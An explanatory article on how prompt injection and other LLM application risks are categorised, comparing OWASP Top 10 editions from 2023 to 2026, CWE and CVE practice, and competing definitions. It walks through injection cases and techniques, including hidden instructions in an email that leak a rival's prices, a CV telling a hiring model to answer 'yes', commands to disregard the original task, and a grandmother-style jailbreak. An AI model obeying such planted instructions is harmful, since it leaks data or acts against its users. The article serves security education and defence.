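# Prompt injection and other LLM application vulnerabilities: why the categories keep changing

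## LLM applications and what a stable category of attack would be

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM application is ordinary software that passes text to such a model and uses the answer, for example by showing it to a person or acting on it. Chatbots on company websites, coding assistants and programs that draft email are all LLM applications.

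Security bodies sort attacks on LLM applications into named categories. The best-known list is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, first published in 2023 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. A second edition followed for 2025 and a third on 3 August 2026. OWASP (2026) presents the third as a guide to the most critical security risks in such software. Between editions, OWASP has renamed, widened and reordered categories. Whether that does any harm depends on what people use the categories for and on what exactly has changed. A category's meaning can shift under the same name, and analysts can disagree about what belongs in a category even when its meaning stays the same.

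### An email assistant, step by step

Suppose Dana, who buys parts for a small manufacturer, has an assistant in her mail program. A supplier writes to ask when the firm will pay his invoice. Dana clicks "draft a reply", and four things happen.

1. The application assembles the context, which is all the text, images and other input that the model receives for one response. At the top goes the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions: help Dana answer her mail, be brief, never discuss one supplier's terms with another. Dana's request and the supplier's message go underneath.
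2. The application retrieves a document. The model learned nothing in training about this firm's payment terms, so the application searches the company's document store for passages that resemble the message and adds the best matches to the context. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
3. The model calls a tool, which is a function that the application makes available to it. The model cannot run anything itself. It produces a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the inputs (here, a lookup in the accounts system and the invoice number), and the application runs the lookup and adds the result to the context.
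4. The model writes a reply, and the application displays it on Dana's screen next to a "send" button.

An agent is an LLM application in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. Dana's assistant is a limited agent. It would be much more autonomous if the developer let the model repeat the third step any number of times and send the reply without Dana's click. Agents are appealing because they spare the user from carrying out each step. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), a model without tools suggests a list of steps "and you become its hands".

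The common standard for connecting tools to LLM applications is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced in 2024. In the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), the host is the LLM application, in this case Dana's mail assistant. A server is a service that provides tools or data, such as the accounts system. A client is the connector inside the host, and according to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, each client maintains a connection with a single server. Besides tools, a server can offer resources (documents or records for the model to use as context) and prompts (reusable templates). Under the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), a client may begin with a discovery request, and the server replies with the protocol versions and capabilities it supports. The important point for security is that whoever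 runs the server writes the descriptions of its tools, and the host gives those descriptions to the model.

By the time the model writes its reply, its context contains text from several people. The developer wrote the system prompt, Dana made the request, and a stranger wrote the email. The retrieved passage may also be a stranger's work, because a company's document store includes contracts and attachments sent by outsiders. The result of the accounts lookup may include a free-text note that someone copied from an invoice. If an outside firm runs one of the MCP servers, the context includes that firm's text too. Dana sees very little of this. An SC Media article produced with OWASP lists system prompts, developer instructions and tool schemas (the formal descriptions of what a tool accepts) among the "hidden context" that applications supply to a model but do not intend for users.

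All of it reaches the model as text in one sequence. *CWE-1427*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, states that the model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious as a result. That is a little too strong, since MITRE also recommends building prompts that mark off user input from the developer's instructions, and rates the effectiveness of doing so as "moderate". Such prompts create a weak boundary, which should not be relied on to stop every attack.

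In this example, the model sends a tool call to the accounts system and a draft reply to Dana's screen, where her mail program will interpret any formatting or links in it. Once she presses "send", the reply goes to a third party, the supplier.

### Four things a category can name

Now suppose the supplier's message has a second paragraph, in white type on a white background. It contains a request, addressed to the assistant instead of Dana, for a rival supplier's prices. The application searches the document store for passages that resemble the message, so the hidden paragraph causes it to retrieve the rival's contract. Despite its system prompt, the model includes the prices in a friendly reply, which Dana sends in a hurry.

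That attack can be correctly classified by its weakness, technique, route of entry or harm, and each would make a sensible name for a category. The weakness is that the application mixes a stranger's words with the developer's instructions and gives the model no dependable way to separate them. The technique is prompt injection, which is input that makes a model behave in ways the developer did not intend. The route of entry was an incoming email. When the input arrives inside content that the model reads, instead of from the user's keyboard, people call it indirect prompt injection. The harm was the disclosure of confidential prices.

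MITRE's *CWE Glossary* separates most of these. It defines a weakness as a condition in a component that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, and an attack pattern as the common approach to exploiting a weakness. Its nearest term for the route of entry is "interaction point", the place in the code where input arrives from outside. The CWE-1427 entry also separates the weakness from the attack. MITRE titles it "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting" and gives "prompt injection" only as an alternate, "attack-oriented" term that people use whether the cause is this weakness or a different one.

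Distinguishing the four is useful because one can change while the others stay the same. MITRE describes the harm from CWE-1427 as "entirely contextual". A model might produce a racial slur, or, if the application feeds its output to a code interpreter, an attacker might run programs on the machine. In one of MITRE's examples, a small program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two catalogue numbers. An attacker enters a number followed by a request for pirate verse about a parrot, and the chatbot writes it. This does no significant harm, though the weakness is the same one through which Dana's firm lost its price list.

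The repair differs too. In the parrot case, MITRE's fix is a line of code that rejects any input except a catalogue number. Dana's developer can't do that, because a legitimate email may contain anything. The same harm can also come from unrelated causes. The rival's prices would also have leaked if a colleague had saved the contract in a folder that suppliers can open, and no defence against prompt injection would have prevented that.

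Some incidents also involve several weaknesses in sequence. MITRE calls this a chain, in which a "primary" weakness creates the conditions for a "resultant" one. CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, lists a real case involving a library that turns questions into database queries and charts the results. An attacker could use prompt injection to change the charting code and run arbitrary Python. The resulting code injection has its own entry, CWE-94, so an analyst could reasonably file the case under either number.

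OWASP's list mixes techniques, harms, weaknesses and routes. The 2026 edition, as described in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, includes prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency and supply chain. Prompt injection is a technique, and sensitive information disclosure is a harm. Excessive agency (giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs) is a design weakness, and supply chain is mostly a route. Dana's incident fits at least two of these headings, and arguably three, even when classified correctly.

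### What CVE, CWE and a Top 10 are for

Three instruments do most of the naming in this field, and they do different jobs.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register gives identifiers to specific flaws in specific products, so that people can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. CVE Numbering Authorities, many of them software makers covering their own products, assign the identifiers. Flaws that a developer could fix independently should get separate identifiers, while conditions that cause trouble only in combination should get a single one, so the register counts something closer to repairs than to attacks.

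CVE-2024-3303, a record from 2025, describes a vulnerability in GitLab, a software development platform. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, reproduces the record's summary. An attacker could extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task list) "using prompt injection". The record's title gives the weakness, and the summary gives the affected versions, the technique and the harm, but not how the attacker's text got in.

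The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the catalogue that contains CWE-1427, lists types of mistakes that are not tied to particular products. MITRE (2009) distinguished a weakness from a vulnerability by describing a weakness as a general type of developer error, which may have no bearing on security until it appears in deployed software where an attacker can reach it. According to MITRE's *New to CWE*, each entry must include a summary of the mistake, its typical consequences, ways to reduce it and examples from real products. Developers use the catalogue as a common language, and organisations use it to evaluate tools that claim to find weaknesses. Under the CVE Program's rules, every record in the CVE register must state the type or cause of the flaw and should use a CWE entry to do so, though it may list more than one.

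OWASP's Top 10 lists are meant to help developers, data scientists and security staff improve and prioritise their strategies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. A list for setting priorities has to be short, and it should change when the risks change. But according to Real Python, security teams also use the LLM list as a coverage checklist when they plan defences and test attacks. A checklist needs clearer boundaries between its categories than a list of priorities does.

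### Three kinds of stability

"The categories keep changing" can mean three different things.

*Definitional stability* means that a definition covers the same cases over time. A category's name is a poor guide to its stability, because the name can change while the cases stay the same, or stay the same while the definition widens to cover more cases. When a definition changes, counts from different years are no longer comparable, and a rise in incidents may only reflect a wider definition.

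*Sorting stability* means that two competent people, given the same definition, put the same case in the same category. A definition can go unchanged for a decade and still fail this test if its wording is vague or it overlaps with neighbouring definitions.

*Rank stability* means that a category keeps its position in an ordered list from one edition to the next. Unlike the other two kinds of stability, it depends on the rest of the list, since a category can fall because something else has become more urgent. It also depends on the ranking method. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions of OWASP's list, but that OWASP says it would not make the top ten if the ranking used raw incidents alone.

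Sorting stability is the hardest of these to observe from outside, because it takes a second opinion on many cases. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring it. The study audited the CWE labels in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the main public source of enriched CVE records, for 15,556 flaws in open-source software from 2017 to 2026. Its tool uses language models to read the advisory, patch and code for each flaw and pick the best-fitting CWE entry. The tool's choice matched the database's label exactly in 49.70% of cases. In another 31.37%, the database's label was different but defensible, usually because catalogue entries overlap, and in 3.63% it looked wrong.

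Some of that disagreement comes from the tool's own errors, since it picked the right entry for only 85 of 100 cases that people had carefully labelled. The exact-match figure is therefore not a clean measure of how often two human experts would agree. The evidence of wrong labels is stronger, because the researchers checked all 564 suspect labels by hand and confirmed that 434 were wrong. One recurring error is confusing a consequence with its cause. In one case, a program could reuse a number that its encryption method requires to be unique, which could let an attacker work out a secret key. The database had filed the flaw under exposure of sensitive information, the consequence, instead of under reuse of the number. Nong and colleagues also found that the accuracy of labels varied more with the organisation that assigned the CVE than with the year, the project or the programming language.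 This is roughly what poor sorting stability looks like in practice, since the label depends on who assigns it. Hardly any of this evidence concerns language models. In August 2026, GCVE listed only 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427.

That entry has a stable definition but lacks the other kinds of stability. MITRE published CWE-1427 in November 2024, and its change history up to January 2026 records edits to the references, the real-world examples and one technical field, but none to the description. Two analysts could still classify Dana's incident differently. One might file it under CWE-1427 because the description covers externally provided data in a prompt that the model could not tell from the developer's instructions, and the extended description even mentions RAG. The other might file it elsewhere because MITRE's notes for people who assign labels warn that a different entry may be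 needed if the application built its prompt from third-party sources that it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Both would be following the entry as MITRE wrote it. The entry also has no rank to consult, because a dictionary doesn't rank its entries.

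## How the OWASP list changed between 2023 and 2026

Unlike MITRE's catalogue, OWASP's list is ranked, and comparing three editions shows changes in the entries' names, scope and positions. OWASP (2023) published version 1.0 on 1 August 2023 and version 1.1, with the same order, in October. The 2025 edition came out in November 2024. The 2026 column below matches the comparison in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security-testing firm Citadelo, and the order given by SC Media.

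| August 2023 | 2025 edition (November 2024) | August 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Prompt injection | 1 Prompt injection | 1 Prompt injection | Same name and rank |
| 2 Insecure output handling | 5 Improper output handling | 10 Improper output handling | New name in 2025 |
| 3 Training data poisoning | 4 Data and model poisoning | 5 Data and model poisoning | New name and wider scope in 2025 |
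| 4 Model denial of service | 10 Unbounded consumption | 6 Unbounded consumption | New name and wider scope in 2025 |
| 5 Supply chain vulnerabilities | 3 Supply chain | 4 Supply chain | Shorter name in 2025 |
| 6 Sensitive information disclosure | 2 Sensitive information disclosure | 2 Sensitive information disclosure | Same name |
| 7 Insecure plugin design | – | – | Gone in 2025; subject split between supply chain and excessive agency |
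| 8 Excessive agency | 6 Excessive agency | 3 Excessive agency | Same name, wider scope in 2025 |
| 9 Overreliance | 9 Misinformation | 7 Misinformation | New name and focus in 2025 |
| 10 Model theft | – | – | Partly merged into unbounded consumption in 2025 |
| – | 7 System prompt leakage | 8 Hidden context exposure | New in 2025; new name and wider scope in 2026 |
| – | 8 Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 Vector and embedding weaknesses | New in 2025 |

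A plugin was an add-on that a model could call during a conversation, much like the tools in Dana's mail program. Overreliance meant trusting a model's output without checking it. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text. RAG systems compare embeddings to find passages that resemble a question, so "vector and embedding weaknesses" are mostly problems with the search step.

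The 2025 edition changed which categories were on the list, while the 2026 edition mostly changed their order. When it announced the 2025 list, OWASP (2024) attributed both additions to demand from its community, which wanted guidance on RAG and had seen real exploits that exposed system prompts. The 2026 edition added and removed no categories, but Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* reports that existing entries were expanded to cover new risks. Prompt injection now includes attacks hidden in images or audio. Poisoning now includes tampering with fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, though the 2023 definition of poisoning already mentioned fine-tuning.

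Some secondary accounts of these changes contain mistakes. SecureLayer7's *OWASP Top 10 LLM And GenAI Security Risks And Preventions [2026]* lists excessive agency as a new entry in 2025, though it was eighth in 2023. Invicti, another security company, says excessive agency climbed the most in 2026, but it rose three places and unbounded consumption rose four.

The codes also cause confusion because OWASP numbers entries by rank, so a code's meaning changes when the order does. LLM06 was sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. Seven of the ten codes have stood for three different entries, and only LLM01 has always meant the same thing. OWASP adds the year ("LLM06:2025"), which removes the ambiguity as long as people include it. A test report that mentions only "LLM06" could refer to any of the three entries.

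For a while it was also hard to tell which edition was current. OWASP's page for the new edition is dated 3 August, but *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an overview on a Taiwanese site for IT professionals, found that OWASP's landing page still presented the 2025 list as the latest on 12 August. According to OWASP (2026), people downloaded the new edition more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours.

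### How far the entries moved

The simplest measure of movement, the sum of the places each entry gained or lost, comes to 18 between the 2025 and 2026 editions. Improper output handling fell five places, unbounded consumption rose four, excessive agency rose three and misinformation rose two. Supply chain, poisoning, hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses each fell one.

Ten entries can move at most 50 places in total, which happens if the list is reversed. A random shuffle would average 33. By this measure, the 2026 order clearly resembles the 2025 order, but OWASP did more than adjust it slightly.

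Spearman's rank correlation is a common alternative. It squares each entry's movement, *d*, so long moves weigh more. For a list of *n* entries,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 58}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.65$$

A value of 1 means an identical order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means a complete reversal. The 58 is the sum of the squared moves (25 + 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1), and output handling accounts for 25 of it. Removing output handling from both lists and renumbering the other nine entries raises the correlation to 0.80.

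Both measures also count entries that changed rank only because other entries moved past them. Supply chain and poisoning each fell one place because excessive agency overtook them. Hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses fell because two entries rose above them and only one dropped below them. Six of the ten entries are still in the same order relative to each other, so the new ranking amounts to moving the other four. Help Net Security reports that voters placed misinformation, one of those four, near the bottom, but it climbed because it ranked near the top in incident records, which had a quarter of the weight for the first time.

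Eight entries in the 2023 list have a recognisable successor in the 2025 list. Model denial of service fell six places and became unbounded consumption. Sensitive information disclosure rose four, output handling fell three, supply chain and excessive agency rose two each, and poisoning fell one. Prompt injection stayed first, and overreliance, which became misinformation, stayed ninth. These moves total 18 places, which is coincidentally the same as the total from 2025 to 2026. The average was 2.25 places for eight entries in about 15 months, compared with 1.8 places for ten entries in the following 20 months or so. The maximum of 50 doesn't apply to the earlier period because it assumes that the same ten entries appear in both lists.

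In Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, project leader Steve Wilson gave reasons for two of the climbs. He said developers had often assumed that models would protect private data, but repeated leaks had shown otherwise. Supply chain risks had been mostly theoretical when the first list came out, and there had since been concrete cases of poisoned models and datasets. Both reasons are claims about what happened in practice, and they would justify reordering the list even if no definition had changed. Some of the early movement has no such explanation. In draft 0.5 of the first list, OWASP (2023) ranked insecure plugins tenth, but they were seventh in version 1.0.

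### Which entries count as the same

The figure of 18 for 2023 to 2025 depends on treating overreliance and misinformation as one entry, and model denial of service and unbounded consumption as another. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*, which Manjesh S. wrote for the security company HackerOne, labels both misinformation and unbounded consumption "new", but also explains that misinformation replaces overreliance and that unbounded consumption includes the old denial of service entry. Under those labels, only six entries have an old rank to compare. Unbounded consumption could also be treated as the successor of model theft, which its 2025 definition includes. Both ranked tenth, so this would remove the six-place fall from model denial of service to unbounded consumption.

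| Rule for matching 2023 to 2025 | Entries matched | Places moved | New entries in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match by subject, with denial of service as the ancestor of unbounded consumption | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Match by subject, with model theft as the ancestor | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Follow Manjesh S.'s labels | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Match only identical names | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The strictest matching rule gives the least movement because it counts more entries as new, and a new entry has no earlier rank to move from. A low total can therefore mean either that the list was stable or that so many entries were new that few could be compared, so it only makes sense alongside the number of new entries. The choice of rule hardly matters for 2025 to 2026, because the only doubtful match is hidden context exposure. Counting it as new leaves nine entries that moved a total of 17 places.

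Even the two entries commonly called new in OWASP's 2025 list cover problems that OWASP had described under other headings in 2023. Version 1.1 (OWASP, 2023) included an attacker asking a model to repeat its system prompt as an example of prompt injection. Under insecure plugin design, it gave the example of a plugin that lets an attacker switch to someone else's store of embeddings.

Insecure plugin design no longer has its own entry. The entry had covered only the writing of plugins. OWASP had placed third-party plugins under supply chain, and most of its examples of excessive agency were plugins that could do more than their job required. Those two entries therefore already covered much of the subject when OWASP removed the heading. They appear to have absorbed it, but this is an inference from the texts, since OWASP's announcement did not name a successor.

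### From denial of service to unbounded consumption

In 2023 OWASP defined model denial of service as an attack in which someone causes a model to use an exceptional amount of resources, which makes the service worse for everyone and may run up costs. Most of the examples involve flooding the context window, the maximum length of text that a model can process at once.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* instead starts with the application, which is vulnerable when it allows "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model to produce output). This can lead to denial of service, economic loss, model theft and degraded service. A Japanese translation of the entry, *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, gives the example of "denial of wallet", where an attacker exploits pay-per-use pricing to run up a bill the victim can't afford.

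OWASP presented the change as an expansion to cover resource management and unexpected costs. The 2023 document already mentioned costs, but inconsistently. Its one-paragraph summary gave the harm as "service degradation or high costs", while the full entry described a decline in service, with high costs as a possible extra. An attack that ran up a bill without slowing anything down therefore matched the summary but arguably not the entry. The 2025 wording covers such an attack.

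The new definition also covers cases with no attacker. Suppose Dana's colleague asks a more autonomous version of the mail assistant to reconcile ten years of invoices on a Friday evening, and it runs in a loop until Monday. Under the 2025 list, this is unbounded consumption because the application let the loop run. It would not have been model denial of service under the 2023 list, because nobody attacked anything.

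The second concerns model theft. One way to steal a model is to ask it a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers. That fits the new definition, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the 2026 text still refers to theft through "model cloning". But the 2023 entry also covered intruders who break into the place where a company keeps its model, and disgruntled employees who leak the files. Neither needs to run the model, so the merger left these kinds of theft without an obvious heading.

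The emphasis changed again in 2026. According to Eric, OWASP describes the problem as a cost asymmetry, in which an attacker spends very little to trigger a disproportionately expensive computation. It names MCP as an example of a tool protocol that can turn one request into a chain of further operations. Suppose Dana's firm limits each user to 20 requests a minute, and an email causes her assistant to look up 300 invoices one at a time, calling the model again after each. The limiter counts one request, but the firm pays for 300 model calls. Citadelo therefore recommends limits counted in tokens (the word fragments by which providers usually charge), hard spending caps and automatic stops for loops.

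Counts from 2023 and 2026 are therefore not comparable. The ranks don't show this, since the entry fell from fourth to tenth in the same edition that widened it.

### From system prompt leakage to hidden context exposure

OWASP gave system prompt leakage its own entry, but the name fits the definition badly. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* defines the risk as sensitive information in the system prompt that the developer did not intend anyone to discover. It adds that a system prompt is not a secret and that developers should not use it as a security control. A Japanese translation with more of the entry, *LLM07:2025 システムプロンプトの漏洩 (System Prompt Leakage)*, states that disclosure of the prompt is not itself the real risk. An attacker who talks to the application for long enough can work out many of its restrictions anyway. The real mistakes are storing a password in the prompt or relying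 on the model to decide what each user may do.

So the name describes an event, while the definition describes a weakness that exists whether or not the event occurs. Two analysts could easily disagree about a chatbot that recites a system prompt with nothing sensitive in it, because the behavior clearly fits the name but hardly counts as a vulnerability under the definition.

The 2026 edition keeps the advice but extends the entry to all of an application's hidden context, including, according to Eric, policy text retrieved through RAG. The entry applies whether an attacker extracts, infers or reconstructs the text. OWASP tells developers to assume that attackers will discover all of it, to keep credentials out of it, and not to rely on it alone to stop users from doing things they aren't allowed to do.

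This is a sensible response to how applications changed. In Dana's assistant, the system prompt is a small part of what the model receives. A password in a tool description is as exposed as one in the system prompt, and a narrow category would have given developers an excuse to protect only one of them.

Replacing system prompt leakage with hidden context exposure makes the boundary with sensitive information disclosure less certain. The rival supplier's prices that Dana's assistant leaked came from a retrieved contract. Under the 2025 list, this was sensitive information disclosure and plainly not system prompt leakage. Under the 2026 list, the classification depends on whether a retrieved contract counts as hidden context, as a retrieved policy does. Eric separates the two entries by saying that sensitive information disclosure concerns what leaked, while hidden context exposure concerns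 a particularly common place for it to leak from. That is a fair reading, but it means one leak can belong to both.

### Routes of entry, amplifiers and impacts

A diagram in OWASP's 2026 document partly explains such overlaps. Eric describes the ten entries as three rings. The outer ring contains routes of entry, the middle ring contains amplifiers that make a successful attack more damaging, and the centre contains three final impacts. Attacks move inwards, while defenders work outwards, starting with the impacts their system can least tolerate.

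The four amplifiers are excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. Supply chain is a route of entry, and prompt injection and poisoning fit naturally in the same group. That leaves sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation as the impacts.

An example from the 2023 document shows how an attack passes through the rings. A tool that uses a model to gather information for a harmless question reads text on a web page that causes it to request far more pages than it needs. The text is a prompt injection, the tool's freedom to keep making requests is excessive agency, and the wasted computation is unbounded consumption. OWASP listed this example under model denial of service in 2023, but all three labels are correct.

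Most serious attacks have a route of entry, an amplifier and an impact, so if a list draws its entries from all three, they will overlap however carefully OWASP defines them. Version 1.1 already contained notes to separate neighbouring entries, such as output handling and overreliance. These notes can help when two entries are of the same kind, but an attack with both a route of entry and an impact can still fit an entry for each.

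Eric had sorted the same ten entries before he saw OWASP's diagram, and his groups were different because he sorted by where a developer should defend. He put six entries together because their main defences apply while an application is handling a request: giving the model the least access it needs, checking permissions outside the model, and checking its output before using it. This group contains prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, which are on opposite sides of OWASP's diagram. His grouping is probably more useful to a developer deciding what to build, while OWASP's is better for an analyst reconstructing an incident.

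An analyst could reduce the disagreement by recording one label from each ring instead of choosing a single category, but some disagreement would remain. All four amplifiers have dashed borders in the diagram, which means that they can belong to more than one ring. Excessive agency, for instance, can also be a route of entry when a tool the model has already called turns out to be malicious. OWASP also notes that some supply chain attacks cause their impact directly. And if the three impacts are the ones above, they leave out some obvious harms. In another of the 2023 examples, a web page contains instructions for an assistant to delete its user's email. The route is prompt injection and the amplifier is excessive agency, but the loss of the messages is not a disclosure, a large bill or a false statement.

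## Prompt injection: what counts as one

Prompt injection has kept its name and its first place on OWASP's list, but people who use the term disagree about whether it needs an attacker, whether the user can be that attacker, and whether the text has to contain an instruction.

### Where the name came from

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted a way to make GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI sold to developers, disregard an instruction to translate. The developer's part of the prompt was an instruction to translate a sentence into French. The sentence itself contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a taunt, and the model printed the taunt. It did so even when the developer's part included a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

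Simon Willison, a programmer who co-created the Django web framework, named the problem the next day. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, compared it to SQL injection, in which a program pastes untrusted input into a database command. Developers were building GPT-3 software in much the same way, joining a fixed instruction to whatever the user typed. The name spread quickly. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work, and users soon got it to threaten the president. A day later Willison linked to an Ars Technica article about the bot with "prompt injection" in its headline.

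In these examples the user was the attacker. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, as Dana was. According to *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), their methods include leaving the injected text on a web page until a model retrieves it, emailing it to an automated system, and tricking a person into pasting it into a chatbot.

Even the split between direct and indirect injection is unclear when a user pastes in someone else's text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines direct injection as the work of a malicious user and indirect injection as text from an external data source. A user who copies a "useful prompt" from a forum, unaware that it contains an injection, is not malicious but still enters the text themselves. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) would call this direct because it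 classifies injections by where the text ends up in the context. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ here because the first depends on who the attacker is.

### Injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its safety training is meant to prevent. Many people treat "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" as synonyms, or one as a type of the other. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, wrote that he had always thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. According to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Goodside had posted an attack that used invisible text, a user called Pliny the Prompter questioned whether it was prompt injection, and Willison replied and distinguished the two terms.

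Willison set out the distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking at length in a March 2024 post in his series *Prompt injection*. Prompt injection is an attack on an application, and it works because the application joins untrusted input to the developer's prompt. Jailbreaking is an attack on the model's own safety filters. Willison argues that if nothing joins trusted and untrusted text, there is no prompt injection.

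His main reason is practical. One well-known jailbreak asks the model to play a late grandmother who used to read out recipes for napalm. A product trained to detect such requests would probably miss an email that asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to an outside address. Forwarding sales figures isn't forbidden, and Dana might ask for it herself. The request is harmful only because it came from a stranger, and a filter trained on forbidden topics doesn't check who sent it.

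Willison also concedes that prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap a lot. In 2023, many of ChatGPT's restrictions on image generation came from text that OpenAI had placed in the context. A user who used a prompt to get around one of those restrictions was breaking a safety rule through prompt injection. If OpenAI had trained the same rule into the model instead, the same prompt would have been only a jailbreak. Under Willison's definition, the classification can therefore depend on where a company puts its rules, which outsiders usually can't see.

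### The definitions OWASP and NIST use

OWASP counts jailbreaks as prompt injection. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines the vulnerability as occurring when "user prompts alter the LLM's behavior or output in unintended ways", whether or not a human could see or read the input. The definition doesn't mention an attacker. OWASP plainly means to include indirect injection, so "user prompts" has to cover any input, even though a literal reading would exclude the supplier's text in Dana's incident.

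OWASP calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" (quoted in Security Boulevard, 2025). According to OWASP's Japanese translation of the passage, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in the system prompt and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. OWASP therefore agrees with Willison that the two need different repairs, but still groups them. The grouping is less helpful to someone choosing a defence, but it is defensible in a list of priorities, because the owner of a public chatbot has to worry about both and may not be able to tell which one caused a particular embarrassing answer.

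SC Media reports that OWASP described prompt injection in relatively narrow terms in 2023, closely linked to jailbreaks, and had a broader view by 2025. That contrast is a little overdrawn, because the 2023 entry, OWASP's *LLM01*, already included indirect injection. In its example, a job applicant uploads a CV containing a prompt injection that makes the employer's model recommend the applicant whatever the CV says. The clearer change is that the 2023 definition began with an attacker and the 2025 definition doesn't need one. Another page on OWASP's website, Sarsekar and Mirzan's *Prompt Injection*, does require an attacker, so it would exclude accidental injections that the 2025 definition covers.

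The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a different term, "agent hijacking", in its *Technical Blog* of January 2025 on how to test for such attacks and in a request for information about the security of agents (Federal Register, 2026). NIST defines agent hijacking as inserting malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, to make it take unintended, harmful actions. NIST says this is "also known as indirect prompt injection", but the two terms are not quite synonyms. A program that reads CVs and answers yes or no takes no actions and is hardly an agent, but an instruction planted in a CV is a standard example of indirect injection.

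### A formal definition

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, gave one of the earliest formal definitions. They start with the job that the user wants done, the *target task*. It has an instruction, $s^t$, and data, $x^t$. The application joins them, which the symbol $\oplus$ represents, and passes the result to the model, $f$. Without an attack, the application returns

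$$f(s^t \oplus x^t)$$

The attacker has a different job in mind, the *injected task*, with its own instruction, $s^e$, and data, $x^e$. The attack, $\mathcal{A}$, is any method of combining these with the original data to make compromised data, $\tilde{x}$:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

The application then returns $f(s^t \oplus \tilde{x})$. Under this definition, a prompt injection attack modifies the data so that the application accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task.

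In the paper's running example, a hiring manager's application checks whether an applicant has three years' experience with PyTorch, a programming library. The question is $s^t$ and the CV is $x^t$. The applicant adds an instruction to print a word ($s^e$) and the word to print, "yes" ($x^e$). The simplest form of $\mathcal{A}$ puts these at the end of the CV. Other forms add a line break first, tell the model to disregard its earlier task, or insert a fake answer so that the task looks finished. Combining all of these worked best in tests on ten models and seven tasks.

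The definition assumes that the attacker can change $x^t$ but not $s^t$, which excludes a user who jailbreaks a chatbot. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the model, which excludes poisoning during training.

The words "instead of" fit Dana's case awkwardly, because her assistant did write the reply she asked for and also included a rival's prices. Liu and colleagues would presumably still count her case, since they say that an attacker may want only a limited change to the correct response. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) avoids the problem by treating two questions separately: whether the attacker got the result they wanted, and whether the model completed the original task correctly. In Dana's case the answer to both may be yes. The paper also requires that the attacker got the result because the model followed the planted instruction.

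*SoK: PIAtlas* has a definition that covers direct injection too. It divides the context, $C$, into a system prompt $s$, a user message $u$ and pieces of data $d$, such as retrieved documents and tool outputs. The attacker inserts some text, $x$, into $u$ or $d$, and tries to maximise the chance of success:

$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr_{R \sim \text{LLM}(\mathcal{T}(C,x))}\left[\text{JUDGE}(R,O) = \text{True}\right]$$

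$V^k$ is the set of all texts of length $k$, and $\mathcal{T}(C,x)$ is the context with the attacker's text in it. $R$ is the model's response, which can vary between runs, so the formula uses a probability, $\Pr$. JUDGE is a yes-or-no test of whether the response achieves the attacker's objective, $O$, in violation of the application's policy. The "sup" is the highest probability any text of that length could reach. *SoK: PIAtlas* also requires that the attacker write $x$ to make the model treat it as an instruction with high authority.

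The reference to policy means that nobody can say whether a response was a successful injection until somebody has decided what the application is allowed to do.

| Definition | Does it need an attacker? | Can the user be the attacker? | Must the text work as an instruction? | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison, 2024 | Yes | Yes, if the application adds a developer's prompt | Not stated, though his examples do | Applications |
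| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Applications |
| OWASP, 2025 | No | Yes | No | Any use of a model |
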